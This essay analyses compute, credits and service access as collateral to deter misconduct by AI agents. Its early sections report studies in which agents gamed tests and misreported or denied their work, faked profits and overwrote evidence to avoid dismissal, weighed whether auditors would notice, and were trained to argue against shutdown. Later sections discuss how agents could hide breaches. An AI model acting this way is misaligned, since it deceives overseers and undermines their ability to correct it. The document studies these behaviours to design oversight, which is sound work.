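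Dismissal is more like losing the means to act than losing a token is. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a simulated company's accounts. The agent read the raw financial files, calculated revenue and expenses, and reported the net profit to the board. In its instructions, the researchers told it that consecutive losses would lead to its dismissal, that it was working autonomously, and that there might be nobody fully monitoring it. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in each of the next three.

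Every report for the profitable years was accurate. For the loss years, the agents claimed a false profit in 31 of 60 reports, and in 23 of the 60 they destroyed the evidence by overwriting the raw data.

| Model | False profit, first loss year | False profit, second loss year | False profit, third loss year | Raw data overwritten, all loss years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 |
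| Qwen3-235B | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 15 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 |

When Lu and colleagues asked the agents about the changes and pointed to the evidence, every model except GLM-4.5 denied altering the raw data. A simple defensive prompt helped only a little.

With five runs per model, the differences between models could easily be chance. The threat of dismissal was present in both profitable and loss-making years, so comparing them doesn't show whether the agents wanted to avoid dismissal or had a more general tendency to give the board good news.

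Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 test cases that combine 20 fields of work, ten AI roles and five kinds of crisis. In one case, an AI system that allocates medical resources faces a more efficient competitor and can secretly alter the competitor's test results. Each case offers a safe choice that may lead to the system's shutdown and a risky choice that protects the system but may harm people or break the law. The tested model writes its thinking and makes a choice twice, once for users to see and once in an "inner thought" that the prompt describes as hidden.

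Across 20 models, the share of inner thoughts with the risky choice ranged from almost zero to 93%. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 92.7% of its inner thoughts and in 0.9% of the thoughts it wrote for users. The figures for Grok 4 were 68.2% and 2.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 made the risky choice in only 2.9% of its inner thoughts, but it refused to answer about a third of the cases. GPT-oss-120B refused nearly all of them.

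The high figures probably overstate how these models would act. Asking for a secret thought that differs from the public one invites the model to write a character with something to hide. When Lu and colleagues asked for a single thought and choice instead, Llama 3.1 8B chose the risky option in 4.1% of cases, compared with 45.9% in its inner thoughts. One of the Qwen models reversed the usual pattern, choosing the risky option in 25.3% of cases in public and 1.3% in private. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish a model's real thoughts.

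Another of their tests is more relevant to in-kind stakes. They told models that fulfilling their mission was the most important thing and that after shutdown they could no longer help anyone. This raised Qwen3-8B's share of risky choices from 8.2% to 46.4%, while telling it that its operation benefited society raised the share only to 14.6%. Two other small models showed the same ordering, with much smaller increases. This result is expected under the resource argument, because shutdown matters more to a model whose prompt presents it as the end of its task. But the researchers also told the model what to prioritise, so some of the effect may be obedience.

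### Why a dismissal threat is different from a bond

The financial agent could reduce its risk of dismissal by cheating, whereas cheating makes an agent under a bond more likely to lose its collateral, so the incentives are opposite even if the agent is equally averse to both losses.

The condition (p − f) × L ≥ G makes the difference precise. Suppose an honest report of another bad year leads to dismissal nine times in ten (f), and a faked report leads to it three times in ten (p). Then p − f is −0.6. If the agent values the loss from dismissal at $1,000, faking the report saves it $600 on average. If it values the loss at $10,000, faking saves $6,000. A larger threatened loss therefore makes faking more tempting, so no loss is large enough to deter it.

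A badly written bond can also reward dishonesty. If an investment agent forfeits its compute whenever the client's fund loses money, it can keep its compute by hiding a loss but not by reporting it honestly. Forfeiture has to depend on misconduct, such as an unauthorised trade or a false report, and an agent that honestly reports a bad result has to keep its stake.

Ozer and Nti tried threats on newer models in a second study. They gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would count as accepted only when all tests passed. An agent could pass only by editing the tests or by writing code that violated the specification, and the researchers counted either as cheating.

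Ozer and Nti found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Across the three models that cheated, the rate was 68% with no added pressure, 67% under a threat of shutdown and 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. The separate figures for shutdown and failure come from an exploratory analysis. Ozer and Nti's preregistered combined test was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

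The shutdown threat was again a source of pressure, not a penalty for cheating, so the result doesn't show that a bond would fail. But it does make SurvivalBench harder to generalise from, because the threat of shutdown didn't noticeably lead these newer models to cheat.

Some prompts also said that a human auditor would review every file change. This notice raised the apparent chance of detection without mentioning any loss. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of attempts without the notice and 75% with it. Kimi K3, which Ozer and Nti added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without it and 26 of 60 with it. DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. The prospect of an audit therefore reduced cheating in some models even with no stake attached, so a bond experiment would have to separate the effect of the audit from the effect of the stake.

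The models' statements about themselves predicted their behavior poorly. GPT-5.6 had refused every dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas. When asked to imagine human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of 100 refusals and never cited the risk of getting caught, yet it was one of the two models that cheated less when given notice of an audit. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes cited that risk, but the notice hardly changed how much they cheated.

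### How a large stake can backfire

Although SurvivalBench doesn't test a bond, the concealment it found could occur under one. Once an agent has cheated, it can protect its stake by hiding the evidence. If concealment costs the agent C and lowers the chance of forfeiture to q, cheating and then hiding it doesn't pay only if

C + q × L ≥ G

In the running example, a $1,200 stake is just enough to deter the agent from taking $300. Suppose the agent can spend $60 to alter its records, which cuts the chance of forfeiture from one in four to one in ten. Cheating then costs it $60 plus an expected forfeiture of $120, leaving an expected gain of $120. The client would have to double the stake to $2,400 to restore deterrence.

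A larger stake also makes concealment more worthwhile. With $1,200 at stake, the agent would pay up to $180 to reduce its chance of forfeiture from 25% to 10%. With $2,400 at stake, it would pay up to $360, which might buy better concealment. An agent with more at stake can also justify a longer and more expensive appeal against a correct finding.

When compute is scarce, a compute bond can deter an agent more than a cash bond, but it also gives the agent more reason to hide a breach. Increasing the bond may achieve little if the evaluator relies on records that the agent can edit, as the financial agent could.

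The threat of a loss can also give an agent a reason to hide honest mistakes. If an agent accidentally deletes a client's file and will forfeit its compute if anyone finds out, the client would much rather hear about it at once, but the agent does better by staying quiet. A bond can reduce this conflict if the agent forfeits little or nothing for errors it promptly reports and much more for errors it conceals. Those terms also weaken the deterrent against careless work, so the client has to decide whether concealment or carelessness is the worse problem.

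Current models already show some of the behaviour that would undermine a bond. Ozer and Nti had two models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, examine the reasoning and reports from all 467 attempts in which an agent had cheated, including GPT-5.6 Sol's own. In 35% of these attempts, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Only 30% of the reports clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification. Kimi K3 was an exception, clearly disclosing the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating attempts.

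An agent that has already lost its whole stake, or is certain to lose it, has no reason to hold back. If it forfeits all 1,000 GPU-hours for the first breach, it has no more hours to lose for a second. Taking 250 hours for each breach would preserve some deterrence, but the penalty for the first breach would be smaller. One advantage of in-kind stakes over cash is that losing enough compute or access can stop the agent from acting at all, while an agent that loses a cash deposit may still have everything it needs to do more damage.

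### The objection to threatening AI systems

Even if forfeiture works, it may be wrong to use it on AI systems. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith favours rewarding an AI system for cooperating over deterring it from non-cooperation, and is very wary of deterrence on moral and prudential grounds.

Developers create AI systems, shape their motives and restrict their options, usually without giving them a way to refuse the work. If these systems have interests that matter morally, threatening them makes an already troubling relationship worse. At the very least, the standards for punishing people should apply, so any punishment should be limited, humane and proportionate, and should take account of what the offender understood.

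Carrying out a threat means using one's power to make someone else worse off, even when this no longer serves any other purpose. Conflicts in which powerful agents carry out threats against each other could be extremely destructive, and threatening AI systems may be imprudent because it could help normalize such conflicts. An AI system might also adopt a policy of ignoring threats so that nobody gains by making them.

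The moral concern depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter, but deterrence depends only on how they behave. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the systems need only act as if they can make deals. So neither success nor failure in a bond experiment would show whether a model can suffer.

Developers could also make models care more about losses. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to argue against their own shutdown by pointing to the context, working relationships and unfinished work that a shutdown would destroy. In a sample conversation, a judge scored the trained model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it argued its case openly, without refusing or deceiving. This training might make an in-kind stake more effective, but it would do so by giving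 the model an interest that forfeiture would harm. It could also give the model a reason to resist legitimate shutdown.

The natural reply to Carlsmith is that a bond, unlike a threat, is an agreement. An agent that declines to post 1,000 GPU-hours loses the job but keeps its hours, whereas an agent that rejects a demand to obey or be shut down gets shut down. A bond that the agent is free to refuse can make both sides better off, because it lets a client hire an agent it otherwise couldn't trust. If the forfeited hours go to the client that the agent wronged, forfeiture can also compensate the client as well as punish the agent.

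I find this reply sound for an agent that holds assets, understands the terms and can refuse.

It is much weaker when the developer owns the compute the agent runs on and trained the agent to accept any terms, because the agent then has no real alternative.

Rewards can often avoid the problem. Carlsmith suggests rewarding cooperation with things that are useful for many goals, such as limited control over a safe compute cluster. Suppose a client promises an agent 1,000 GPU-hours for honest work. An agent caught cheating loses the chance to earn those hours, which deters it about as much as forfeiting a bond of the same size. But the client has to pay for the hours on every honest job. A bond is cheaper for the client because the honest agent only gets back what it already had.

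### The missing experiment

A direct test would give an agent its own multi-session project, a budget of money and compute, and access to a data service. The agent would then take on a job for a client and post one of three stakes: $250, 100 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, or its access to the data service, which would cost $250 to replace. Each stake would take equally long to replace. If the agent forfeited its stake, the experimenters would actually take it away, and the agent would have to continue its project without it.

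The temptation and the chance of an audit would be the same for every stake. The coding tasks used by Ozer and Nti are a useful starting point, but they need changing. When the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no cheating occurred in 280 attempts. Much of the original cheating may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, and a bond can't add deterrence if clarifying the rule already stops the misconduct. The new task would need a clear rule and a real benefit from breaking it. For example, using a confidential file could improve the results of the agent's own project without reducing the project's need for money, compute or access.

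Two comparison groups would help explain any effect. One would post no stake, and the other would post credits that buy nothing, with the same warning about audits and forfeiture. If the worthless credits deterred cheating as well as GPU-hours did, the models would be responding to the warning and not to the loss. The experimenters should also vary the size of the stake, since an agent that weighs consequences should cheat less as the stake grows. They should try several wordings too, given how much the label mattered in Teo's game.

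The experiment should include an open market, a shortage that outlasts the project's deadline, and a surplus of compute that the agent can't sell. In the open market, the threat of losing any of the three stakes should deter equally. The threat of losing compute should deter more than the threat of losing cash in the shortage, and less in the surplus. If it deters more in all three conditions, that would suggest the models react to the idea of losing compute, regardless of how the loss would affect their plans.

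The experimenters should record how often agents cheat, refuse the bond, hide a breach or dispute a correct finding. They would also need models that cheat some of the time, since a bond can't reduce cheating in a model that never cheats. If 68% of agents cheat without a stake, about 120 independent attempts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Comparing the stakes with one another would take more attempts. Ozer and Nti spent $14.23 on 600 short attempts, so even a much longer version should be affordable.

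The hardest part of testing how an agent responds to a threatened loss is making sure that it has something to lose. An assigned project gives the agent a goal for the length of the test, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a hired agent with several jobs to finish. The test would reveal much less about a misaligned model pursuing a goal nobody knows about.

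## Compute credits and machine time as collateral

To use compute as a stake, a client has to work out what the pledged compute is worth, find someone who can hold it, and be able to take it away. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from the chip rental market and from cryptocurrency.

### Chip-hours, tokens and capability

An agent could pledge compute in at least three units. It could pledge chip-hours, such as 480 hours on an H100, the Nvidia chip that runs many AI systems. It could also pledge a number of tokens from a named model, or enough compute to do a fixed amount of work to a fixed standard, such as answering 4,000 PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy. A client could choose the quantities so that each stake costs $1,200 to replace on the day the agreement starts, but the three replacement costs would soon differ.

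A stake fixed at one level of capability loses value fastest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the share of the replacement cost that remains after t months is

R(t) = 13^(−t/12)

This gives 81% after one month, 53% after three, 28% after six and 8% after a year. Since an agent's loss can't be much larger than the replacement cost, after three months a $1,200 stake of this kind deters only about as much as a $632 stake.

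Individual cases also differ widely from the average. In Epoch AI's own example, the price of a 75% score on a science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At those prices, replacing the 4,000 answers would have cost $1,200 at the start and $1.60 at the end, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

Chip rents, by contrast, have both fallen and risen. Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, cut its prices for several kinds of Nvidia chip, including the H100, by up to 45% in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserved time on the newer H200 by about 15%. Purchase prices can rise too. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. A chip-hour therefore holds its value much better than a fixed level of capability, but a client can't count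 on its price rising or falling.

Better software lets the same chip do more work, so an H100-hour can become cheaper to rent and more useful at the same time. If rents fell 20% in a year while the cost of a given capability fell 13-fold, a chip that shared fully in the improvement would do about ten times as much work per hour. The true figure would be lower because some of the improvement comes from newer chips. An agent with a fixed amount of work would need fewer hours each month. If it couldn't sell the spare hours, losing them would matter less to it, even though their market price had fallen only 20%.

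Tokens of a named model fall in between. The vendor can cut the model's price or retire it, so the agreement has to specify a substitute. An agent that forfeits these tokens can switch to any other model that does the job, so its loss depends on the price of the cheapest adequate model. When a rival releases a cheaper one, the agent has less to lose, even if the named model's price stays the same.

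Even a chip-hour is not a uniform unit. *Agora* (2025), which proposes charging for the resources a job consumes, finds that workloads renting the same hardware at the same hourly rate differ by up to 45 times in their use of individual resources. To compare different chips, the market has started to use a Standardized Compute Unit, which *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) defines as one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with preset coefficients for other chips. If an agreement accepted any chip at these rates, an agent would presumably pledge whichever one the coefficients overvalued most. An agreement that names the chip, the location and the dates is safer.

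### Why unused machine time is lost

The value of machine time depends on when it can be used, because nobody can store it. If a chip sits idle from midnight to one o'clock, its owner can't sell that hour the next day. Wheat traders buy in a glut, store the wheat and sell it in a shortage, which raises the low price and lowers the high one. Traders can't do this with chip-hours, so the value of a chip-hour can fall close to the running cost when chips are idle and rise steeply when every chip is busy.

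*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) works out such a price by borrowing from electricity markets, where storage is also difficult. Leaving out a scaling factor, the price of a request to an AI model is

network cost + energy × (local electricity price + site power premium) + GPU time × GPU premium

The site power premium applies only when the data centre has reached its power limit, and the GPU premium only when the chips are fully booked. A request to a half-empty data centre costs only the network and energy charges. When the chips are fully booked, the GPU premium rises until demand fits the available chips.

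Under this pricing, the value of a stake depends heavily on when its hours can be used. If energy costs 10 cents per chip-hour, 1,000 hours on a quiet night would cost about $100 to replace, while 1,000 hours in a fully booked week might cost $2,500 or far more. A pledge of 1,000 hours that the agent could use at any time in the next year would be worth more than either, because the agent could wait for the busiest week.

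Most providers charge a flat hourly rate instead, so a shortage may create a waiting list without raising the listed price. The virtual price of an hour then rises above its market price, and a client who values the stake at the listed price will miss the increase.

### Price benchmarks and the delayed futures market

Until recently, even the ordinary rental price was hard to find. In August, Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that an H100-hour had no published price, and that two companies could unknowingly pay very different rates for the same capacity.

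CME Group, which runs several American commodity exchanges, planned to change this with futures, contracts whose payoff depends on a later price. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) covers two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Each contract represents 730 GPU-hours, about one chip running for a month, so at $2.50 an hour it covers $1,825 of rent. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months, starting on 5 October 2026. The contracts settle in cash against rental indices from Silicon Data, so the buyer never receives computing time.

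The US regulator of these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has been cautious. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which buyers and sellers mostly agree prices privately, and prices vary widely by provider, region and type of contract. The CFTC worries that dominant companies could influence the price, and doubts, for now, that compute is standardised and liquid enough to support a normal commodity market.

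EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the CFTC had extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November because of "novel or complex issues". The regulator then decided to add at least 60 more days, which rules out trading before early 2027, according to 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times. CME's chief executive has complained about the length of the review because the prediction market Kalshi already offers something similar, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). In December 2026, CME's contracts are still awaiting approval, as is a rival plan from Nodal Exchange and the index company Compute Desk.

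Because the indices don't depend on the futures, a client could use one to value a stake today. Their quality is uncertain, though. The Chinese report mentions practitioners' concerns that some indices rely on unverified quotes, especially from thinly traded retail platforms. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that the Silicon Data indices track on-demand prices, which may differ from what a customer pays for the capacity it uses. For an agent on a long-term contract, replacing its compute could therefore cost much more or less than the index price.

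Futures would add a forward price, which is a better guide to a stake's value in six months than a guess about depreciation. They would also let a client hedge the compensation it expects from a stake. Suppose an agent pledges 1,460 H100-hours at $2.50, worth $3,650, and the client sells two contracts covering those hours. If the rent falls to $2.00, the hours lose $730 and the contracts gain $730, so the client is fully covered. But the agent would now lose only $2,920 by forfeiting the hours, so the stake is a weaker deterrent, and the hedge doesn't change that.

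### A top-up rule

To restore the deterrent, the agent has to pledge more when the price falls. Let L be the loss the client needs to threaten, Q the number of pledged hours and P the index price. The client also applies a discount, h, for errors in the index and for any further fall before the agent can respond. The stake is large enough when

(1 − h) × Q × P ≥ L

To secure $1,200 with machine hours priced at $2.50 each and a 20% haircut, an agent has to pledge 600 hours. If the price drops to $2.00, those hours count for $960 after the haircut, and the agent has to add 150 more.

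One of the few advantages of compute as collateral is that the stake becomes more valuable in a shortage. Returning hours when the price rises, as a broker would return excess margin, would turn the bond into a dollar bond and lose this advantage. A one-way rule, under which the agent adds hours after the price falls and gets none back until the end, keeps it. An honest agent gives up more under this rule in a shortage, so it will probably ask for a higher fee.

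An agent that misses a top-up should have to stop work, but it shouldn't forfeit what it has already pledged. Otherwise an agent that has done nothing wrong could lose its collateral because chip rents fell. Baxi's proposal to seize the bond on every demotion has the same flaw.

A stake fixed at a level of capability loses value so quickly that the client may prefer to ask for the full amount at the start. The stake must still be worth enough when the dispute period ends, since the agent can cheat on the last day of the job. A three-month job with a one-month dispute period needs an initial stake of $1,200 × 13^(4/12), or about $2,820.

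The rule doesn't account for how much the agent needs the hours it has pledged. Chip rents fall when chips are plentiful, which is also when an agent is most likely to have hours it can't use. At the index price, 750 hours may be worth $1,500 even though the agent would willingly give up all of them. Adding more surplus hours wouldn't help, so the client should be able to demand the top-up in cash.

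### Locking up future hours

An escrow holder can't take custody of machine time itself, because an hour disappears whether or not anyone uses it. If the holder kept one chip idle for a month to secure a pledge of 730 hours, none of the pledged hours would be left at the end of the month. Escrow only works with claims on future hours, which are a provider's promises to supply compute later.

Prepaid credits are the simplest claim on compute, but an agent generally can't transfer them to an escrow holder, and they can expire. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both sold prepaid API credits that expired a year after purchase and could not be refunded. If an agent pledged credits that expire in two months as collateral for a three-month job, it would have nothing at stake in the last month.

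The provider could solve both problems by freezing the credits itself. The agent, the client and the provider would sign an agreement under which the provider moves the credits into a frozen balance, pauses their expiry and waits for the evaluator's decision. The pause is also necessary to protect honest agents, because their credits could otherwise expire during a long dispute that they eventually win.

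Freezing credits leaves the client and the agent dependent on the provider's survival. Customers with unused prepaid balances usually rank as ordinary unsecured creditors when a company goes bankrupt, and may recover little. If the provider has a chance s of failing before it returns the stake, whether or not the agent cheats, the condition becomes

p × (1 − s) × L ≥ G

With s at 5%, the stake in the running example has to rise from $1,200 to about $1,263, and an honest agent loses $63 on average. That loss is tolerable, but a worse problem is that even a solvent provider may fail to deliver in a shortage, by limiting usage or delaying customers who pay less. The claim would then be least reliable during a shortage, which is the situation that makes compute attractive as a stake.

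A transferable claim would let someone other than the provider hold the stake, though the provider would still have to supply the hours. A physically settled contract, in which the seller delivers actual chip time, could serve as such a claim. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the CFTC has also asked for comments on physically settled compute swaps. However, the CFTC expects most early contracts to settle in cash because delivering compute poses infrastructure problems. Srinivasan (2026) reported in November that Compute Desk had raised $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures, and that some of the money would go towards physical delivery technology. If that technology succeeds, it could be more useful for compute stakes than the CME futures, since a cash-settled contract provides only money.

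### ClawCoin

Li and colleagues propose ClawCoin, a token that tracks the price of compute. It avoids the custody problem because it isn't a claim on any compute. Their design has four parts.

The price basket starts with the public price lists of companies that sell access to AI models. For each model and vendor, the system calculates the cost of several standard jobs, each with a set number of input and output tokens. It takes the median across vendors for each model to limit any one vendor's effect on the result. It then takes a weighted average across models, smooths the index, and caps its movement in each update period. In a test with five vendors, one raised its input price by 50%. The index rose by 11.8% when the system used the mean and by 1.9% when it used the median, and the cap limited the movement to 1% per period.

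An oracle, a service that supplies outside data to a blockchain, then publishes the index. Either a committee jointly signs the value, or independent reporters submit their own values and the system takes the median. If the published value becomes too old, the system stops issuing tokens and queues redemptions.

The reserve vault issues and redeems the tokens. When the index stands at its starting level, an agent that deposits $1,200 in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, receives 1,200 tokens. If the index rises 20%, those tokens entitle the agent to $1,440. The extra $240 has to come from the vault's buffer or from returns on its reserves. Li and colleagues show that the vault can't absorb price rises that keep outpacing its returns. In their harshest test, with sustained price growth and a rush to redeem, the vault honoured only 61% of redemptions promptly and then paused.

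In the settlement layer, an escrow contract holds tokens for each task and pays them out when the agent doing the work submits a signed receipt. If no receipt arrives in time, the contract refunds the tokens. One transaction can pay a chain of subcontracted agents, and if any payment fails, none goes through. These mechanisms are for paying agents, and the escrow contract has no procedure for finding misconduct, so a client that wanted to use ClawCoin as a stake would have to add one.

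Li and colleagues tested how much compute a fixed balance could still buy after costs jumped. In their simulation, a dollar balance lost up to 24.7% of its purchasing power and ClawCoin lost up to 1.9%. But an agent that kept its money in dollars and adjusted its own budget with a private index lost up to 6.8%. For a stake between two parties, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the indexing rather than the token. The two parties could write a dollar bond whose size follows an agreed compute index, and avoid relying on a new vault.

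An indexed stake also loses value when list prices fall. ClawCoin would probably fall more slowly than Epoch AI's 13-fold rate, because its basket follows the prices of particular models and deliberately does not adjust for quality. A new model that does the same work for a tenth of the price affects the index only after ClawCoin's governance process adds it to the basket.

The main limitation is that forfeiting ClawCoin, like forfeiting cash, reduces an agent's purchasing power but not its computing capacity. In the earlier sold-out example, an agent that forfeited $2,500 in ClawCoin would still finish its project on time. Its loss would exceed $2,500 only if list prices rose, and list prices don't reflect how long buyers have to wait for compute.

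### Taking compute away

Cancelling credits is the easiest form of forfeiture because the provider only has to change a number in its own database, and it can reverse the change if an appeal succeeds. But unless the provider also suspends the agent's account, the agent can buy new credits from it, so the penalty amounts to a fine when chips are readily available.

Cutting a reservation does more damage in a shortage, because the agent loses its place on particular chips at a particular time. The evaluator also has to decide quickly, because the stake shrinks as the reserved time passes. Suppose the agent has pledged a reservation of 21 chips for the 48 hours from Wednesday evening to Friday evening, about 1,000 chip-hours, and can use them unless it defaults. If the evaluator needs 24 hours to decide, half of the stake is left to take when the agent cheats on Wednesday evening, and none when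 it cheats on Thursday evening.

Asking the provider to freeze the reservation as soon as the client makes an accusation would hurt honest agents badly. In the sold-out example, an agent that couldn't use its hours before Friday's deadline ended up $15,000 worse off, and it would lose just as much even if the evaluator cleared it on Saturday. It is better for the agent to pledge a reservation that starts after the dispute period ends. The agent then keeps all of its current compute, and the whole stake is still there when the evaluator decides. This only works if the agent will still need compute then.

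Credits and reservations both depend on a provider that can refuse service. An operator that owns its chips has no such provider, but hardware licences could create similar control. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design for "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. Public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features this needs, so a firmware update might be enough. Someone with physical access could still tamper with a chip, though Petrie thinks this could be expensive and hard to do reliably to thousands of chips.

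Petrie wrote about export controls and doesn't discuss stakes, but the same mechanism would work for a stake. The operator would agree to let the licensor withhold the next licence if an evaluator finds misconduct. The operator would still own the chip, but the licensor could cut off future machine time on it.

Withholding a licence is wasteful, however. A provider that cancels credits can sell the time to another customer, but when a licensor disables an H100 for a month, 730 hours worth $1,825 at $2.50 an hour go unused, and the client gets no compensation. The operator may also run several agents on the same chip, in which case the penalty falls on clients who had nothing to do with the breach. And if the operator can rent other chips, it loses little more than the rent. I would use this method only for operators that own nearly all the compute they use and have nothing else a client could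 take.

### Specialised hardware as an implicit stake

A machine can also act as a stake without escrow or a finding of misconduct, if cheating makes the machine less valuable. The economist Eric Budish analysed this effect in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018).

Bitcoin relies on miners, who run computers in a race to add the next batch of transactions and earn a reward. Someone who controls most of the computing power can reverse their own payments and spend the same coins twice. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that have almost no other use. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, its price would collapse and the attacker's chips would become nearly worthless. If miners used ordinary chips, an attacker could avoid this loss by renting enough of them for a few hours.

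Suppose an attack takes 100,000 chips for ten hours, and each chip costs $5,000 to buy or 50 cents an hour to rent. Renting ordinary chips would cost $500,000. An attacker that owned specialised chips would risk hardware worth $500 million, a thousand times as much. In the deterrence condition, L is the value of the hardware and p is the chance that the attack ruins the currency, so no judge has to impose the loss.

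Budish is uneasy about this defence because it protects Bitcoin only if a successful attack would make the currency collapse, which means the system has to be fragile. It also doesn't deter an attacker who wants the collapse, such as a saboteur or someone who has bet on the price falling.

The chips that run AI agents provide much less of an implicit stake than mining hardware does. An H100 that serves one market for AI agents can serve another customer the next day, so its owner loses little if the first market fails. Credits that work in only one marketplace are closer to mining hardware, because they lose their value if customers abandon that marketplace.

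Even then, most of the loss from a fraud falls on others. If an agent holds $50,000 of a marketplace's $50 million in credits, and a widely reported fraud reduces the value of every credit by 2%, the agent loses $1,000 and everyone else loses $999,000. A Bitcoin attacker that owns most of the mining hardware can't pass on the damage like this. Specialised compute may therefore discourage a large owner from attacking a whole marketplace, but it gives a small agent little reason to treat a single client honestly.

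## Access to models and services as collateral

An agent can keep using a model or data service while its access is pledged as collateral. An honest agent therefore gives up nothing by posting this stake, and nobody has to hold it.

Suppose the currency agent that could pocket $300 pledges its account with the provider of the model it runs on. Before the job starts, the provider promises the client to act on the evaluator's decision. If the evaluator finds misconduct, the provider disables the account for 12 days. If the agent wins an appeal on the third day, the provider restores the account then.

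Using a service today doesn't reduce an agent's access to it tomorrow, so the stake doesn't shrink during the job, unlike a reserved block of chip time. Suspending access also costs the provider little, because it only has to change a setting and forgo some sales. But the client gets nothing from a disabled account.

There seem to be no field trials of in-kind stakes with AI agents, so the best field evidence probably comes from one with human borrowers.

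### Solar power as collateral in Uganda

*Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) studied customers of Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Fenix's most popular system produced 10 watts, enough for LED lamps, a radio and phone charging. Customers bought the system in small instalments, and the battery stopped supplying power whenever a payment was late. After a customer paid off the system, Fenix could use the same ability to shut off the battery to secure a cash loan for school fees.

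In May 2019, the researchers sent a text message to 27,081 customers who had paid off their systems, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan. The loan was for 300,000 shillings ($81), with a deposit of 50,000 shillings ($13) and 100 daily payments of 3,000. The researchers divided the 3,300 at random into four groups:

- The secured group got an offer under which Fenix would switch off the solar system when payments lapsed.
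- The unsecured group got an offer of the same loan without the switch.
- The surprise group got the secured offer, but those who accepted it then learned that Fenix would not use the switch.
- The control group got no offer.

Borrowers in the surprise group accepted the same terms as the secured group but did not risk losing power if they failed to repay, so any difference in repayment between these groups comes from the incentive to repay. The surprise and unsecured groups faced the same incentive, so any difference in repayment between them comes from who accepted the loan.

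Of the households the call centre reached, 44% took the secured loan and 51% the unsecured one. After 200 days, 66% of secured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 47% of unsecured borrowers, so the switch cut default by 19 percentage points. The published article reports a 49-point gain in the lender's annual return, while the 2023 revision of Gertler, Green and Wolfram's working paper *Digital Collateral* (2021) reports a 38-point gain.

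About two-thirds of the fall in default came from the incentive and one-third from selection, though this split is less certain than the total. When Gertler and colleagues measured the share of the loan repaid, the selection effect was not statistically significant, and they couldn't rule out that the two effects were equally large.

Every borrower received the same text reminders, so the switch probably did more than remind people to pay. Borrowers in every group also had to repay on time to qualify for another loan. The researchers estimate that without this shared incentive, the switch's effect on the incentive to repay could have been up to two-thirds larger. By the same logic, an access stake should add less incentive when the agent already has a valuable reputation to protect.

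Among borrowers with a poor record on their original solar loan, nearly all the improvement came from the incentive. That is encouraging, because a stake's effect on an agent matters most to a client when the agent is likely to default.

The researchers also asked households what they would pay for an extra day of power. The switch raised repayment by 10 points more among households whose answer was above the median. Only 3 of those 10 points came from the incentive, as one would expect if a suspension deters people more when they have more to lose. The other 7 came from selection, since people who value their electricity highly don't pledge it unless they are confident of repaying.

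These loans lost money even with the switch, at 3.7% a month compared with 6.9% without it, because the researchers had let in riskier borrowers and offered larger loans than Fenix normally would. Fenix's earlier loans, which used both the switch and its usual screening, had earned 5.1% a month. A client that accepts an access stake from any agent that offers one would be relying on the collateral without that screening, as the researchers did.

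### What carries over to agents

The experiment compared a switch with no switch, not with a cash bond of the same value. It shows that an access stake can work on people, but not that it works better than money.

A missed payment is also much easier to detect than a misreported exchange rate. Fenix's system detected missed payments immediately, so a household that didn't pay was almost certain to be locked out. If an evaluator catches an agent's misreporting one time in four, the same loss deters it a quarter as much.

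The households had no close substitute for their solar power, whereas an agent can often call another model. The researchers' own theory shows why this matters. In their model, a household that can afford to repay does so if

λ × v ≥ P

where v is what the power is worth to it, P is the payment due, and λ is the share of that value it loses in a lockout. For an isolated home with one solar system, λ is close to 1. For an agent with a fallback that is 90% as good, λ is about 0.1.

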